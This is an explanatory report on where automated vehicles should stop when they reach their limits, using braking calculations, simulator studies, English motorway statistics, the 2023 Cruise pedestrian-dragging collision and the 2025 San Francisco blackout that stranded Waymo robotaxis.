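Suppose another car is following at the same speed, 60 metres behind, which is a two-second gap. If its driver reacts after *τ* seconds and then brakes at a rate *b*, it stops in time when

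*vτ* + *v*²/2*b* ≤ 60 + *v*²/2*a*.

The left side is the distance the following car needs, and the right side is the distance available to it, which is the gap plus the distance the front car travels while braking. Solving for *b* gives the braking figures in this table.

| | Front car brakes at 4 m/s² | Front car brakes at 2 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Follower reacts after 1.5 s | Must brake at 3.5 m/s² | Must brake at 1.9 m/s² |
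| Follower reacts after 4 s | Must brake at 8.6 m/s² | Must brake at 2.7 m/s² |
| Follower never brakes | Hits after 5.5 s, 22 m/s faster | Hits after 7.7 s, 15 m/s faster |

An attentive driver can cope with either. A driver who looks away for four seconds can make an ordinary stop if the braking is gentle, but otherwise faces an emergency. In one of Karakaya's simulator studies, drivers braking from 100 km/h reached 9.8 m/s² on average when an obstacle appeared suddenly, and 5.7 m/s² when they could see it well in advance. Braking at 8.6 m/s² is therefore possible on a good road, but it leaves almost no margin on a wet one.

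Brettin and colleagues describe an earlier simulation of a similar problem, in which a remotely driven vehicle on an urban road lost its connection and braked in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. The researchers varied the braking rate and the following driver's reaction time, and concluded that, under their assumptions, this fallback could be unsafe. The robotaxi company Cruise reported the same hazard in practice when it recalled software that could make its vehicles brake unexpectedly when another road user followed closely. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* gives a higher risk of rear-end collision as the reason.

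Gentle braking, however, requires the car to keep control of itself for twice as long, which may be impossible if its power is failing. The problem is worse if the car can only stop in a straight line. If it enters a bend with a radius of 1,000 metres and its wheels stay straight, it will be about 6 metres off course after 112.5 metres and about 25 metres off after 225 metres. A car that cannot steer may therefore have to brake hard and accept the risk of being hit from behind.

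### Shoulders and refuges

A continuous hard shoulder makes the choice easier, because a car can pull onto it at almost any moment if it can get across the traffic. Even a narrow shoulder helps, because Regulation No. 157 lets a car stop on the lane marking when the shoulder cannot fit the whole vehicle. Where a road has only separate emergency refuges, the car has to reach one before its remaining equipment fails.

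A hypothetical car travelling at 30 m/s develops a fault that leaves it 15 seconds of reliable steering and power. If it brakes at no more than 4 m/s², it needs at least 112.5 metres to stop. It can get as far as 337.5 metres by holding its speed for 7.5 seconds and then braking. If refuges are a kilometre apart, the chance that there is one in the 225 metres between these two points is less than a quarter, and without one the car stops in a lane.

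To be sure of reaching a refuge, the car needs backup systems that last about *s*/*v* + *v*/*a* seconds, where *s* is the distance between refuges. That is 41 seconds if the refuges are a kilometre apart and 24 seconds if they are 500 metres apart. Road builders can therefore shorten the time backup systems must last by adding refuges. Where refuges are sparse, car makers can fit backups that last longer. The calculation excludes the time needed to find a gap in traffic, and it applies only if driving on at full speed with a fault is acceptable, which it may not be.

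When a system can predict that it will reach its limit, it can also choose where to stop based on the road ahead. Karakaya suggests it should stop at an earlier stretch with a hard shoulder, even if it could have driven further. The passengers travel less far but avoid a stop in a live lane.

### How occupants and other drivers respond

The argument so far depends on the people involved not intervening in the manoeuvre. Karakaya tested this assumption in four simulated motorway studies in which an obstacle blocked the automated car's lane.

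In a video survey, 49 people watched the car respond in different ways and chose the safest response. When the car was in the right-hand lane, 51% chose moving left past the obstacle, 37% chose stopping on the shoulder, and 12% chose stopping in the lane. But when Karakaya asked where the car should eventually stop, 59% said the shoulder. Participants seem to have wanted the car to get past the obstacle first and stop afterwards, if at all.

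People in a driving simulator acted on this preference. Of 56 participants, about 64% intervened in at least one of two MRMs, although the car could have completed both on its own. Most of those who intervened steered left into the middle lane, about 6 seconds after the car announced its manoeuvre. The interventions led to four accidents and five dangerous situations.

For some participants, Karakaya disabled the pedals and made the steering wheel hard to turn. This had no significant effect on how many intervened. Dangerous events were more common in the group with blocked controls, perhaps because some participants forced the wheel round and then could not brake or accelerate. Karakaya concludes that a car should block all of the driver's controls or none. Blocking the steering completely would require steer-by-wire, which has no mechanical link between the steering wheel and the tyres,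 and it would also remove the driver's last defence if the ADS were wrong.

Information worked better than partial blocking. In a simulator study with 36 participants, Karakaya compared two head-up displays. Both showed the planned path and marked the obstacle, and one also recommended what to do. About the same number of people intervened with each display. But when other vehicles occupied the middle lane, the share who steered left fell from 70% to 21% with the recommendations, and more people stopped on the shoulder or passed on the right.

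The remaining study put 35 participants in other cars. An automated car drove ahead of them, or in the lane to their right, and then stopped in its lane, stopped on the shoulder or swerved left around the obstacle. It braked at 4 m/s², the regulation's limit. These are the results for participants directly behind it.

| What the automated car did | Drivers who came within 1.6 s of a collision | Drivers with critical or fairly critical reactions |
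|---|---|---|
| Stopped in its lane | 24 of 33 | 21 of 34 |
| Swerved left | 16 of 31 | 14 of 31 |
| Stopped on the shoulder | 10 of 29 | 11 of 30 |

The time to collision here is an estimate from the two cars' positions, speeds and accelerations. Karakaya judged the reactions by comparing each driver's braking and steering with that driver's own performance in earlier calm and urgent tests. Stopping on the shoulder did better on both measures. Karakaya counted only one accident. The automated car stopped in the right-hand lane, and a driver in the middle lane, who had no need to react, moved left to give it room and hit a vehicle coming up from behind.

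These results are stronger evidence for the ranking of stopping places than the arguments from speed alone, but they have limits. The participants in the last study were mostly young men, with an average age of 25. The gap to the car in front was only 40 metres at 80 km/h, less than two seconds, so the test was hard. People may also take more risks in a simulator than on a real road. None of these limits obviously favours one kind of stop over another, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the exact proportions.

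Whether drivers intervene may also depend on how long the manoeuvre lasts. Karakaya cites an urban simulator study by Feierle and colleagues in which the warning lasted only 0.7 seconds, the car braked at 10 m/s², and nobody intervened, though there was hardly time to. The 10-second wait in Regulation No. 157 gives drivers a fair chance to take over, but also time to begin a worse manoeuvre than the car's.

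### The Cruise collision of 2 October 2023

In all of these experiments, the automated car had correct information about its location and surroundings. On 2 October 2023, a driverless car in San Francisco lacked correct information about both when it moved towards what it had classed as a better stopping place.

The car belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). A human-driven car in the next lane, about one car length ahead according to Carrier Management (2024), hit a pedestrian. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), filed with the US road safety regulator, describes what followed. The impact threw the woman across the other car and onto the ground directly in front of the robotaxi. The robotaxi steered right and braked hard, but still hit her before coming to a stop. Its ADS had wrongly classed the impact as a side collision, so it then commanded the car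 to pull over out of traffic. The woman was under the car. She survived, but Fortune (2024) reported that it dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres), causing severe injuries.

Cruise had designed its cars to either stay still or pull over after a collision, depending on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. In many cases the car would pull over, which makes sense after a scrape along the door, because a car that stays in the lane could cause another crash. But the car should have stayed still when a person was lying in front of it, and the software made it pull over instead.

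Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review the events and the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes. IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership* reports Exponent's finding that the robotaxi had correctly detected, classified and tracked both the other car and the pedestrian before they collided. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists three later errors behind the robotaxi's decision to move. The system did not detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the robotaxi had hit her, and was wrong about the robotaxi's own position.

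CarExpert reports that, because of a mapping error, the car did not register that it was already in the outermost lane. This error was not a leading cause, but it means the car was trying to reach a lane it was already in, so the manoeuvre could have achieved very little even if nobody had been underneath the car.

Koopman (2024) reviewed both parts of the investigation, the law firm's report and a redacted technical analysis. Koopman attributes the dragging to the car's attempt to reach a minimal risk condition when it had not detected the pedestrian beneath it. The car moved without waiting for remote staff, who seem to have known about the collision at once and might have been able to look first.

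Cruise wrote or paid for all of the evidence used here. Smith (2024) points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and GM, and that its report covers Cruise's internal discussions at length but omits GM's. This matters more for establishing who knew what than for establishing the sequence of events on the road. Exponent's account of those events agrees with the recall report, and both are unflattering to Cruise.

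California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. According to Cruise, one reason the department gave was that the company had failed to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. Two days later Cruise paused its driverless fleet, and in November it recalled the software in 950 vehicles. Cruise said the car would have remained stationary with the updated software.

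Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimates that the old software could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. For a fleet that drives a million miles a month, that is about once every 10 months to 8 years. A fault this rare is hard to find by test driving. Even after Cruise knew what to look for, it needed three weeks of simulations and past driving data to estimate the fault's frequency.

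The update fixed a particular misclassification, but the collision suggests a broader rule that a vehicle should move to a better stopping place only if it has accurate enough information about its situation to get there safely. After a collision, that includes the location of the impact, the car, and everyone who was nearby. The robotaxi was wrong on all three. At least in principle, it also had a warning sign, because someone it had been tracking moments earlier had disappeared close to the car at about the time of an impact. A cautious system would treat that as a reason to stay still.

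After a collision, it may be better to let a car move only when it can account for everyone nearby, and otherwise to have a person check the cameras first. The check would leave the car exposed to traffic for longer, but a few more seconds in a city lane is a small risk compared with moving when someone may be under the car. A passage in the draft UN rules, which the Alliance for Automotive Innovation opposed, would have forbidden a car to move after any collision. This simpler rule would have prevented the dragging in San Francisco, but it could leave a car with a scratched door standing in fast traffic on a motorway.

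Regulation No. 157 did not apply to Cruise, but it addresses a similar problem, with rules that depend on how the car stopped. After an MRM brings a car to a standstill, the car must wait for manual input before driving off, but after an emergency manoeuvre, meaning one to avoid or soften an imminent collision, it may drive off by itself. If the car hits something, the system must respond as national traffic rules require, for example by stopping, and ask the driver to take over. This relies on a driver who can get out and look, and a robotaxi has no driver.

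### Leaving the standstill

Someone also has to decide when a car may leave its stopping place after an ordinary MRM. Kröger and Brettin compare the rules and find that they differ on who makes that decision.

EU law allows the car to resume after its own checks, but ISO 23793-1 always requires human interaction first. Under German rules, the ADS proposes one or more manoeuvres and a remote supervisor accepts one. If the car requests an alternative, the supervisor has to suggest one, which the ADS must then accept. Swiss rules allow only a driver on site to move the car away if the ADS cannot do so by itself.

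The German arrangement lets the ADS and the supervisor catch each other's mistakes. In the Cruise collision, for example, a person with a clear camera view might have refused the pullover. But the supervisor depends largely on data from the stranded car. If the car's cameras or radio link have failed, the supervisor may approve a manoeuvre based on the same incomplete information that caused the stop.

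Kröger and Brettin consider this stage under-specified because the rules describe the operator's qualifications in some detail but give little guidance on what the operator should do. ISO's standard covers the manoeuvre only until the car stops, and most research ends there too. EU law leaves the takeover procedure to the manufacturer's operating manual. Yet the right action depends heavily on why the car stopped. If heavy rain caused the stop, the operator may only need to wait until it clears. After a software error, the car may seem to work normally and then fail again a minute later.

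Partial failures are the hardest to fit into the rules. A car that loses one of its two power supplies can still drive, but it no longer has a backup. The cause of the stop is still present, so under the EU rule the car should stay where it is. If it is in a motorway lane, a short drive to the next exit might be much safer than waiting for a tow truck. Kröger and Brettin find no specification for such cases.

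The operator's workload makes a good decision less likely. One person may supervise several vehicles, with little to do for hours and then an urgent problem on an unfamiliar road. Kröger and Brettin expect errors in these conditions, though fewer as operators gain experience. They want better technical support to help operators recognise a failure quickly and prepare for it before they have to act. They also think an improved ADS could check its own health and plan most of its departure, leaving the operator less to work out.

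The drive away from the stopping place needs a fallback too. Brettin and colleagues consider a remote operator guiding a car through roadworks after it has reached the edge of its ODD. If the connection drops halfway, the operator can no longer control the car, and the ADS may be unable to perform a proper MRM because the roadworks are outside the conditions it was designed for. The car could hit a construction worker, or brake so hard that another vehicle runs into it. Brettin and colleagues therefore propose allowing remote operation only where a separate onboard system can still carry out an MRM without the connection.

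A human driver who takes over in the car also needs help. In Karakaya's simulator studies, most drivers who had let the car stop by itself then pulled out to the left from a standstill and drove slowly in the middle lane, although they could have passed the obstacle on the hard shoulder. Karakaya recommends that the car assist drivers until they are back in traffic, but Regulation No. 157 requires the system to switch off as soon as the car has stopped.

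## What one stopped vehicle does to the traffic around it

A car stopped in a traffic lane relies on other people to notice it, slow down and find a way past. The fourth premise in the case for stopping is that they will, and they usually do. When they don't, another vehicle may hit the stopped car, or drivers may take risks to get around it. The car may also hold up an ambulance or a tram, and its occupants may be in danger whether they stay inside or get out. All four harms contribute to *r*, the rate at which harm accrues while a machine is at rest, but road statistics measure only some of them.

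### Collisions with stopped vehicles

Some of the most useful figures come from England, where National Highways, a government-owned company, runs motorways with and without a permanent hard shoulder. Conventional and controlled motorways both have one, and controlled motorways also have variable speed limits. On dynamic hard shoulder motorways, the shoulder becomes a traffic lane at busy times. All-lane-running motorways have no shoulder, so a driver in trouble has to reach an emergency area beside the road. Radar detects vehicles that stop before reaching one.

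The rates in this table come from National Highways' *2024 Road safety performance overview* and cover 2020 to 2024. They are per hundred million vehicle miles of traffic, not per stopped vehicle.

| Road type | Injury collisions with a stopped vehicle | Deaths and serious injuries in those collisions | Deaths and serious injuries in all collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional motorway | 0.17 | 0.10 | 1.35 |
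| Controlled motorway | 0.15 | 0.07 | 1.30 |
| Dynamic hard shoulder motorway | 0.18 | 0.05 | 1.18 |
| All-lane-running motorway | 0.22 | 0.13 | 1.22 |
| Dual carriageway A-road | 0.49 | 0.24 | 2.71 |

These collisions are rare but severe. They account for 4.1% of injury collisions on the company's roads but 7.2% of deaths and serious injuries. On conventional and all-lane-running motorways, they cause an average of about 0.6 deaths or serious injuries per collision, compared with 0.2 to 0.3 for collisions in which every vehicle was moving.

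Stopped-vehicle collisions are about 30% more frequent on all-lane-running motorways than on conventional ones, and National Highways finds strong statistical evidence of this difference. The 30% figure probably understates the benefit of stopping on a shoulder, because it compares whole roads rather than stopping places. Many drivers on all-lane-running motorways reach an emergency area, and some on conventional motorways stop in a lane. According to National Highways' *Smart motorways stocktake*, 58% of recorded motorway stops were outside live lanes and 14% had no recorded location, which leaves about 28% in live lanes.

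All-lane-running motorways still have a lower overall rate of death and serious injury than conventional ones, because most of the harm on any motorway comes from moving vehicles.

### The risk of a single stop

An ADS deciding whether to stop needs to know the risk per stop, which requires a count of stops. Honest John's *Breakdowns four times more likely on smart motorways* (2025) gives breakdown counts from a freedom of information request. In 2024, 110,212 breakdowns were reported on regular motorways with a hard shoulder and 141,149 on smart motorways, a term that covers the other three types. The ratio of about four in the headline is per mile of road, but smart motorways are much busier, and the ratio per mile driven is about 2.3. Some of the remaining difference may come from better detection, since radar picks up stops that nobody would report elsewhere.

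Dividing the expected number of collisions by the number of these breakdowns gives about one injury collision per 1,600 stops on conventional motorways and one per 3,300 on smart motorways. This reverses the earlier ranking, but it doesn't show that a driver is safer without a shoulder, because the smart motorway total includes controlled motorways, which have shoulders, and probably many short stops that would go unrecorded on a conventional road.

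A separate estimate for all-lane-running motorways avoids some of these problems. In 2023, control room operators confirmed between 1,500 and 2,600 radar alerts a month for vehicles stopped in live lanes. The collision rate that year was 0.21 per hundred million miles, or about 24 collisions, which is roughly one injury collision for every thousand live-lane stops that the radar detected. The estimate is crude, because radar misses some stops and the collision count is not limited to live lanes. The count may also include collisions with cars at the back of a queue, since National Highways counts any collision involving a stationary vehicle.

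One in a thousand is a high risk compared with driving, even if the estimate is wrong by a factor of several. The same roads have about one injury collision in which every vehicle was moving per 21 million vehicle miles. One live-lane stop therefore adds about as much risk of an injury collision as 21,000 vehicle miles of ordinary traffic.

This implies that when an ADS is unsure of something on a motorway, stopping in the lane makes sense only if driving on to the next refuge has more than roughly a one in a thousand chance of causing an injury collision. The risk may well be higher than that if the car has lost its forward sensors, but probably isn't if it cannot classify an object on the verge.

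### How quickly others get a warning

The one in a thousand estimate also comes from roads where operators work hard to warn traffic. The Office of Rail and Road's *Fourth annual assessment of safety performance on the strategic road network* (2026), a regulator's review of National Highways, reports that in tests at 25 sites in 2025 the radar detected 85% of stopped vehicles, in 16 seconds on average. On one stretch of the M1, detection took 47.5 seconds. Traffic officers took an average of 8 minutes 38 seconds to reach a stopped vehicle in December 2025.

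If 1,000 vehicles an hour use the lane, four or five will reach the stopped car before the radar raises an alert, and about 144 before an officer arrives. The first few drivers have to spot the car themselves, as does every driver on a road without radar or electronic signs.

The rate of stopped-vehicle collisions on all-lane-running motorways fell to 0.12 in 2024, but this may not be due to the radar. The number of collisions fell from about 24 to about 14, a small enough change that chance could have played a large part. Roadworks to add 151 emergency areas also changed how these motorways operated that year. National Highways advises against drawing conclusions yet, and the Office of Rail and Road expects no firm ones before 2028.

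### What human breakdowns can show about automated vehicles

These figures come from ordinary traffic, where nearly every stopped vehicle had a human driver. A stopped automated vehicle is much the same obstacle to a driver approaching from behind, so collisions with it should be about as severe, and early warning about as useful.

People usually stop on a motorway because something has gone wrong with the vehicle or its occupants. An automated car may also stop because it has reached the edge of its operational design domain or cannot interpret a scene. Counts of human breakdowns therefore cannot be used to estimate how often automated cars will stop for these additional reasons, or how many of those cars could have reached a shoulder.

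The length of the wait may also differ. A remote assistant might get a robotaxi moving within seconds, whereas a car with a broken axle needs a tow truck. But if the connection fails while the robotaxi is empty, it has no passengers to push it to the verge.

Many of the documented robotaxi stops were on city streets, where traffic is slower and a rear-end collision is less likely to kill anyone, so the motorway estimate of one in a thousand should not be applied there. On narrow streets, obstruction may be a larger problem than collisions.

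### Waiting in or beside the car

A car on the shoulder is out of the traffic lane, but its occupants are still only a few feet from fast traffic. In *Road Deaths*, from Hansard, the record of the UK Parliament, a minister reports that 76 people were killed from 1997 to 2001 in accidents involving motorists on motorway hard shoulders. Yearly deaths ranged from 9 to 24. The figures are old and don't include the number of stops, so they can't be used to estimate the current risk of stopping there.

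Visibility is part of the problem. *Frequency and cost of crashes, fatalities, and injuries involving disabled vehicles* (Spicer, Bahouth and colleagues, 2021) uses federal crash data to estimate how much harm might be prevented in the United States by making disabled vehicles easier to see. CollisionWeek's *Study Says Stopped-Vehicle Crashes Result in Hundreds of Fatalities Yearly* (2021) gives the results as 566 deaths and 14,371 injuries a year on all types of road between 2016 and 2018. The estimate covers crashes in which visibility was likely a factor, so better lights would not necessarily have prevented all of them. A company that makes enhanced hazard lights, and so had an interest in a high figure, commissioned the study.

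Occupants of a car stopped in a live lane have to choose between staying in a vehicle that may be hit and walking through traffic. In its comment *‘Smart' motorways third year progress report*, the AA, a British motoring organisation, advises drivers who cannot get out safely on the passenger side to keep their seat belts on, turn on the hazard lights and call the emergency services.

That advice is meant for someone at the controls. A robotaxi passenger may be in the back seat, unable to reach the hazard light switch and unsure whether the car is about to move again. The ADS or a remote assistant would have to turn on the hazard lights, call for help and tell the passenger which door to use, if any. Tandon and colleagues note that passengers with visual impairments may need sounds or tactile cues just to find and enter an automated vehicle. These passengers would find it much harder to get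 out in a live lane.

### Drivers who swerve around it

A stopped car can cause a collision without being involved in it, as Karakaya's simulator study of following drivers showed. Tandon and colleagues collected publicly reported incidents from real roads, including human drivers swerving around robotaxis that had stopped abruptly during a power outage.

During severe weather in Austin, Texas, in 2024, several automated vehicles pulled over as a precaution. Some partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp, and limited how far ahead human drivers could see. A police officer had to intervene. The vehicles had tried to get out of the way instead of stopping in their lanes, but where they stopped created a new hazard for other road users.

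People also have to guess whether a stopped car will stay where it is. In 2022, police in San Francisco stopped an automated vehicle that was driving at night without headlights. When the officer walked away, the car moved forward briefly, then stopped again with its hazard lights on. Someone standing in front of it or steering around it could not have known it was about to move.

There is no good estimate of how many collisions stopped vehicles cause in this way. If two cars crash while swerving around a stopped car, National Highways counts the crash as a moving-vehicle collision because the stopped car was not hit. The figures for moving-vehicle collisions therefore include some of the harm caused by stopped vehicles.

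### Blocked ambulances and trams

A stopped vehicle can block others for several minutes without causing a collision. Tandon and colleagues cite a 2023 complaint by San Francisco's transport agency that robotaxis had repeatedly made unplanned stops in travel lanes, blocking buses, light rail, streetcars and other traffic. A streetcar cannot steer around a stopped vehicle, as a bus sometimes can. If a streetcar carrying 60 people waits ten minutes, its passengers lose ten hours in total, and any streetcars behind it have to wait too.

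Delays to emergency services can be more serious. According to the same survey, one complaint at a 2024 California hearing was that an automated vehicle had kept police from responding to a mass shooting. In 2025 a food delivery robot, though much smaller than a car, got in the way of a fire engine.

The clearest example is from Austin in 2026, when an automated vehicle reportedly stopped in the roadway near the scene of a shooting, in front of an emergency medical vehicle. First responders had to steer it out of the way by hand. Three people died in the shooting and 14 were admitted to hospital, but the survey gives no evidence that the delay changed the outcome for any of them.

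Most of the survey's evidence comes from news reports, official complaints and testimony. These sources tend to cover the worst incidents and seldom measure the delay, so they cannot show how often machines obstruct traffic, or whether human drivers do so less often. They do show that the problem has occurred in more than one city and with more than one kind of machine.

Driverless vehicles are probably also harder to clear. A firefighter can shout at a human driver, who will usually move at once. With an empty robotaxi, the crew may have to contact the company or take manual control, which takes time away from the emergency.

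### The federal and Texas responses of 2026

In a letter of 8 July 2026 to developers of driverless systems, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2026) described "a clear pattern" of interference with first responders. It cited vehicles that had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke and traffic cones. It did not say how many incidents there had been.

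The letter calls this inability to respond a "functional insufficiency", a term that usually means a system falls short even when all its parts are working. The letter also rejects the idea that emergency scenes are rare edge cases. By Smith's test, such a stop would count as a failure of the ADS.

A car programmed to stop as soon as it detects flashing lights would be less likely to drive into an emergency scene, but more likely to block the road leading to it. Developers have to solve both problems. NHTSA wants vehicles to "get out of the way", which requires the car to work out where the emergency vehicles need to go and then move out of their path.

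The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* reported a deadline of the end of July and noted that NHTSA specified no penalties. The letter itself is less strict about timing. In it, NHTSA asks developers to focus their resources on the problem immediately and says it will schedule meetings by the end of the month to hear their solutions. NHTSA also says it will keep using its enforcement powers against developers that do not address significant safety concerns.

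NHTSA's accompanying announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers*, says the agency has started work on national competency standards for automated vehicles and on its first major safety guidance for their developers since 2017. It does not say whether either will cover where a vehicle may stop.

Texas had acted a few weeks earlier. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reports that new regulations will require licensing, emergency response plans and stronger oversight of automated fleets, after robotaxis blocked first responders. A good response plan could shorten the exposure time, for example by giving fire crews a direct line to the operator and instructions for moving the car, but it would not prevent the car from stopping in the wrong place.

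### What crash rates leave out

None of this shows that automated vehicles are more dangerous than human drivers overall. In Waymo's own published comparisons, which cover tens of millions of miles, its driverless cars had far fewer injury crashes per mile than human benchmarks. If the results hold, an advantage that large could outweigh a lot of harm from bad stops.

On England's all-lane-running motorways, collisions that don't involve a stopped vehicle cause 1.09 deaths and serious injuries per hundred million miles, and those that do cause 0.13. Suppose a hypothetical automated fleet halved the first figure and tripled the second. The total would fall from 1.22 to about 0.94, so the roads would be safer overall even though stopped vehicles had become more dangerous.

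This is a strong argument for not judging automated vehicles by their stops alone, but it compares only crashes. Neither figure includes ambulance delays, and a crash between two drivers swerving around a stopped robotaxi may not appear in the robotaxi's record.

Rates per mile also don't show how long cars stay stopped, because a stationary car adds no miles. Two fleets could each drive a million miles, have one crash and stop in traffic lanes ten times. Their crash rates would be identical, but if one fleet's cars waited two minutes each time and the other's waited 40, the first would have blocked lanes for 20 minutes in total and the second for 400. To compare the disruption, a regulator would need to know how long each car was stopped, where, and whether an emergency vehicle or a tram was waiting behind it.

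A low crash rate is also weak evidence that any particular stop was necessary. A company with excellent crash figures could still reduce harm by having its cars wait in better places.

### San Francisco's broader category

Regulators who want to count such stops need to decide which ones to include. San Francisco complained about unplanned stops in travel lanes, a category based on what other road users encounter. Whether a stop counts as an MRC depends instead on why the vehicle stopped.

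Some hazardous stops may not count as MRCs. A robotaxi may pause for remote assistance, stop because it cannot interpret a police officer's hand signals, or respond to a siren by stopping directly in the ambulance's path. A city that counted only MRCs could miss all of these.

The broader category also has difficulties, because it includes stops that are plainly right, such as braking for a child who runs into the road, and because human drivers make unplanned stops too. A minimum duration would exclude most of the harmless stops, but it would also exclude a stop that blocks an ambulance for 30 seconds.

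## When a whole fleet stops at once

The last premise in the case for stopping is that help arrives before harm builds up. This is usually true when one robotaxi stops in a lane, because a remote assistant is free to look through its cameras, a recovery crew can drive out to it, and other drivers can take a parallel street. But if several hundred robotaxis stop in the same half hour, there are no longer enough assistants, crews or open parallel streets.

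Safety estimates for single vehicles can understate the risk of many stopping at once. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars, each with a one in a thousand chance of needing help in any given hour (these figures are invented). If the cars fail independently, ten or more will need help together in about one hour in nine million, or roughly once in a thousand years. A company that can rescue ten cars at a time would then seem extremely well prepared. But the cars may not fail independently. A blackout or a server fault could stop a hundred of them at once, which engineers call a common cause failure.

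In the earlier inequality, the exposure time *T* of a car that stops alone depends on that car's own problem. When a common cause failure stops many cars, *T* also depends on how many others are waiting. The rate of harm *r* may rise too, because the stopped cars block the detours around one another.

### How California counts stoppages

California has a measure for stops of this kind. The state's Public Utilities Commission licenses robotaxis to carry passengers, and its staff first proposed that companies report every minimal risk condition. Cruise, Waymo and Zoox wanted to report only the stops that ended with someone retrieving the car manually. San Francisco thought even a record of every call for remote assistance could be useful.

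The California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) requires companies to report "stoppage events", in which a vehicle stops and cannot proceed without outside assistance. Companies give monthly totals of stops lasting 30 seconds or more and file an individual report on each stop of two minutes or more. The individual reports include the location and whether the car blocked a travel lane, an intersection or a transit vehicle. Waiting at a red light, yielding and picking up passengers do not count.

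Advice from a remote assistant is a form of outside assistance, so a car that waits three minutes for an answer logs a stoppage event, as does a car with a broken axle that waits an hour for a tow truck. The measure counts stops rather than vehicles, so one car can log several events in an afternoon.

### The San Francisco blackout of 20 December 2025

On a Saturday shortly before Christmas, a power failure blacked out nearly a third of San Francisco, including many traffic lights. The following timeline of what happened to the robotaxis comes from two filings to the Commission. Waymo (2026), filed on 30 January, gives the company's account. The city replied two weeks later with *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which SFMTA wrote with the fire, police and emergency management departments.

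| Time | Event | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | Waymo detects the first dark traffic signals | Waymo |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the electrical substation behind the outage and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic | SFMTA |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo begins returning some cars to its depots because its own facilities have lost power | Waymo |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests to Waymo's remote assistants rise well above their usual volume | Waymo |
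| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out and meets a disabled Waymo car on the way | SFMTA |
| 5:28 p.m. | City staff first call Waymo's hotline about the car blocking the ambulance | SFMTA |
| 5:43 p.m. | Dispatchers call about another car, which is blocking a fire crew on Grant Avenue | SFMTA |
| 5:53 p.m. | A dispatcher is still on hold about the Grant Avenue car | SFMTA |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its ride service | Waymo |
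| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives its largest number of reports about automated vehicles | SFMTA |

The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. SFMTA does not say whether the delay harmed the patient.

The city identified 42 incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. About a quarter of the reports mentioned several vehicles. In seven incidents, stalled Waymo cars blocked city buses or trams, one of which waited 41 minutes.

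Suspending the service did not clear the streets, since the reports peaked afterwards. A company can stop accepting passengers immediately, but cars already on the road still have to drive somewhere, and in a blackout the route to the depot passes through more intersections without working traffic lights.

The blackout that stopped the cars also increased the number of ambulances and fire engines trying to get past them. Emergency dispatchers took about 40% more calls than on an average day, and the fire department's calls rose by 58%, in part because people were stuck in lifts. Waymo's depots, which the company needed to recover its fleet, lost power as well.

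### 829 vehicles and 1,593 stops

Waymo reported that 829 of its vehicles spent time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and logged 1,593 stoppages of at least two minutes. News reports and officials have often mistaken the number of stoppages for the number of vehicles. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) described "more than 1,500 confused robotaxis", and SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled. Waymo had only 829 vehicles in the area during those hours.

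The average was about 1.9 stops per vehicle, which could mean that every car stopped about twice, or that 400 cars stopped four times each while the rest drove normally. Each of the 1,593 stops lasted two minutes or more, so the cars stood still for at least 53 hours in total. The true figure is probably higher, but according to SFCTA, Waymo's representatives declined to say how long the cars had obstructed traffic when city supervisors asked at a hearing in March 2026.

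In over 96% of the stops, the car later drove on by itself. So fewer than 64 ended in manual retrieval, and Waymo later told KQED that it knew of 62. Some of those cars had already parked out of the way of traffic. Under the narrower rule the companies proposed, Waymo would have reported only the manual retrievals and left out more than 1,500 other stops.

The 96% figure is good evidence that the cars were in working order, but it is a poor measure of the harm they caused, because it includes any car that blocked a tram for ten minutes and then drove on.

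### The confirmation request

Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross. In some cases, the car also asks a remote assistant to confirm that it can go, and waits for an answer. These checks caused most of the waiting. *Autonomously navigating the real world*, which Waymo posted days after the blackout, explains that the company introduced them early on as a precaution and that they had worked in smaller outages.

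Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. On an ordinary day, a few cars reach a broken signal and an assistant answers promptly, so each check causes almost no delay. During the blackout, a large part of the fleet reached dark signals at the same time, and each car that sent a request stood still at an intersection until an assistant got to it.

Writing before Waymo gave its explanation, Smith also considered that the outage might have cut the cars' wireless links, or that the cars might have rejected every course the assistants suggested. He suspected that companies were bad at sorting and assigning requests when there were more than the assistants could handle, which could make delays much worse than a staff shortage alone would. Waymo's explanation points to a backlog of requests but doesn't show how well the company managed it.

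### How quickly a queue grows

An example with invented figures shows how a modest overload produces long waits. Twenty assistants each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so they can clear 40 a minute. Normally 30 requests arrive each minute, and hardly anyone waits. A blackout raises arrivals to 60 a minute. The queue now grows by 20 cars a minute, and each new car waits while the assistants clear those ahead of it. After 15 minutes, arrivals fall back to 30 a minute.

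| Minutes after the surge begins | Cars waiting | Wait for the newest car |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60 | 1.5 minutes |
| 15 (surge ends) | 300 | 7.5 minutes |
| 30 | 150 | 3.75 minutes |
| 45 | 0 | None |

The surge lasts 15 minutes, but the queue takes another 30 minutes to clear because, even after arrivals return to normal, the assistants can answer only ten more requests a minute than come in.

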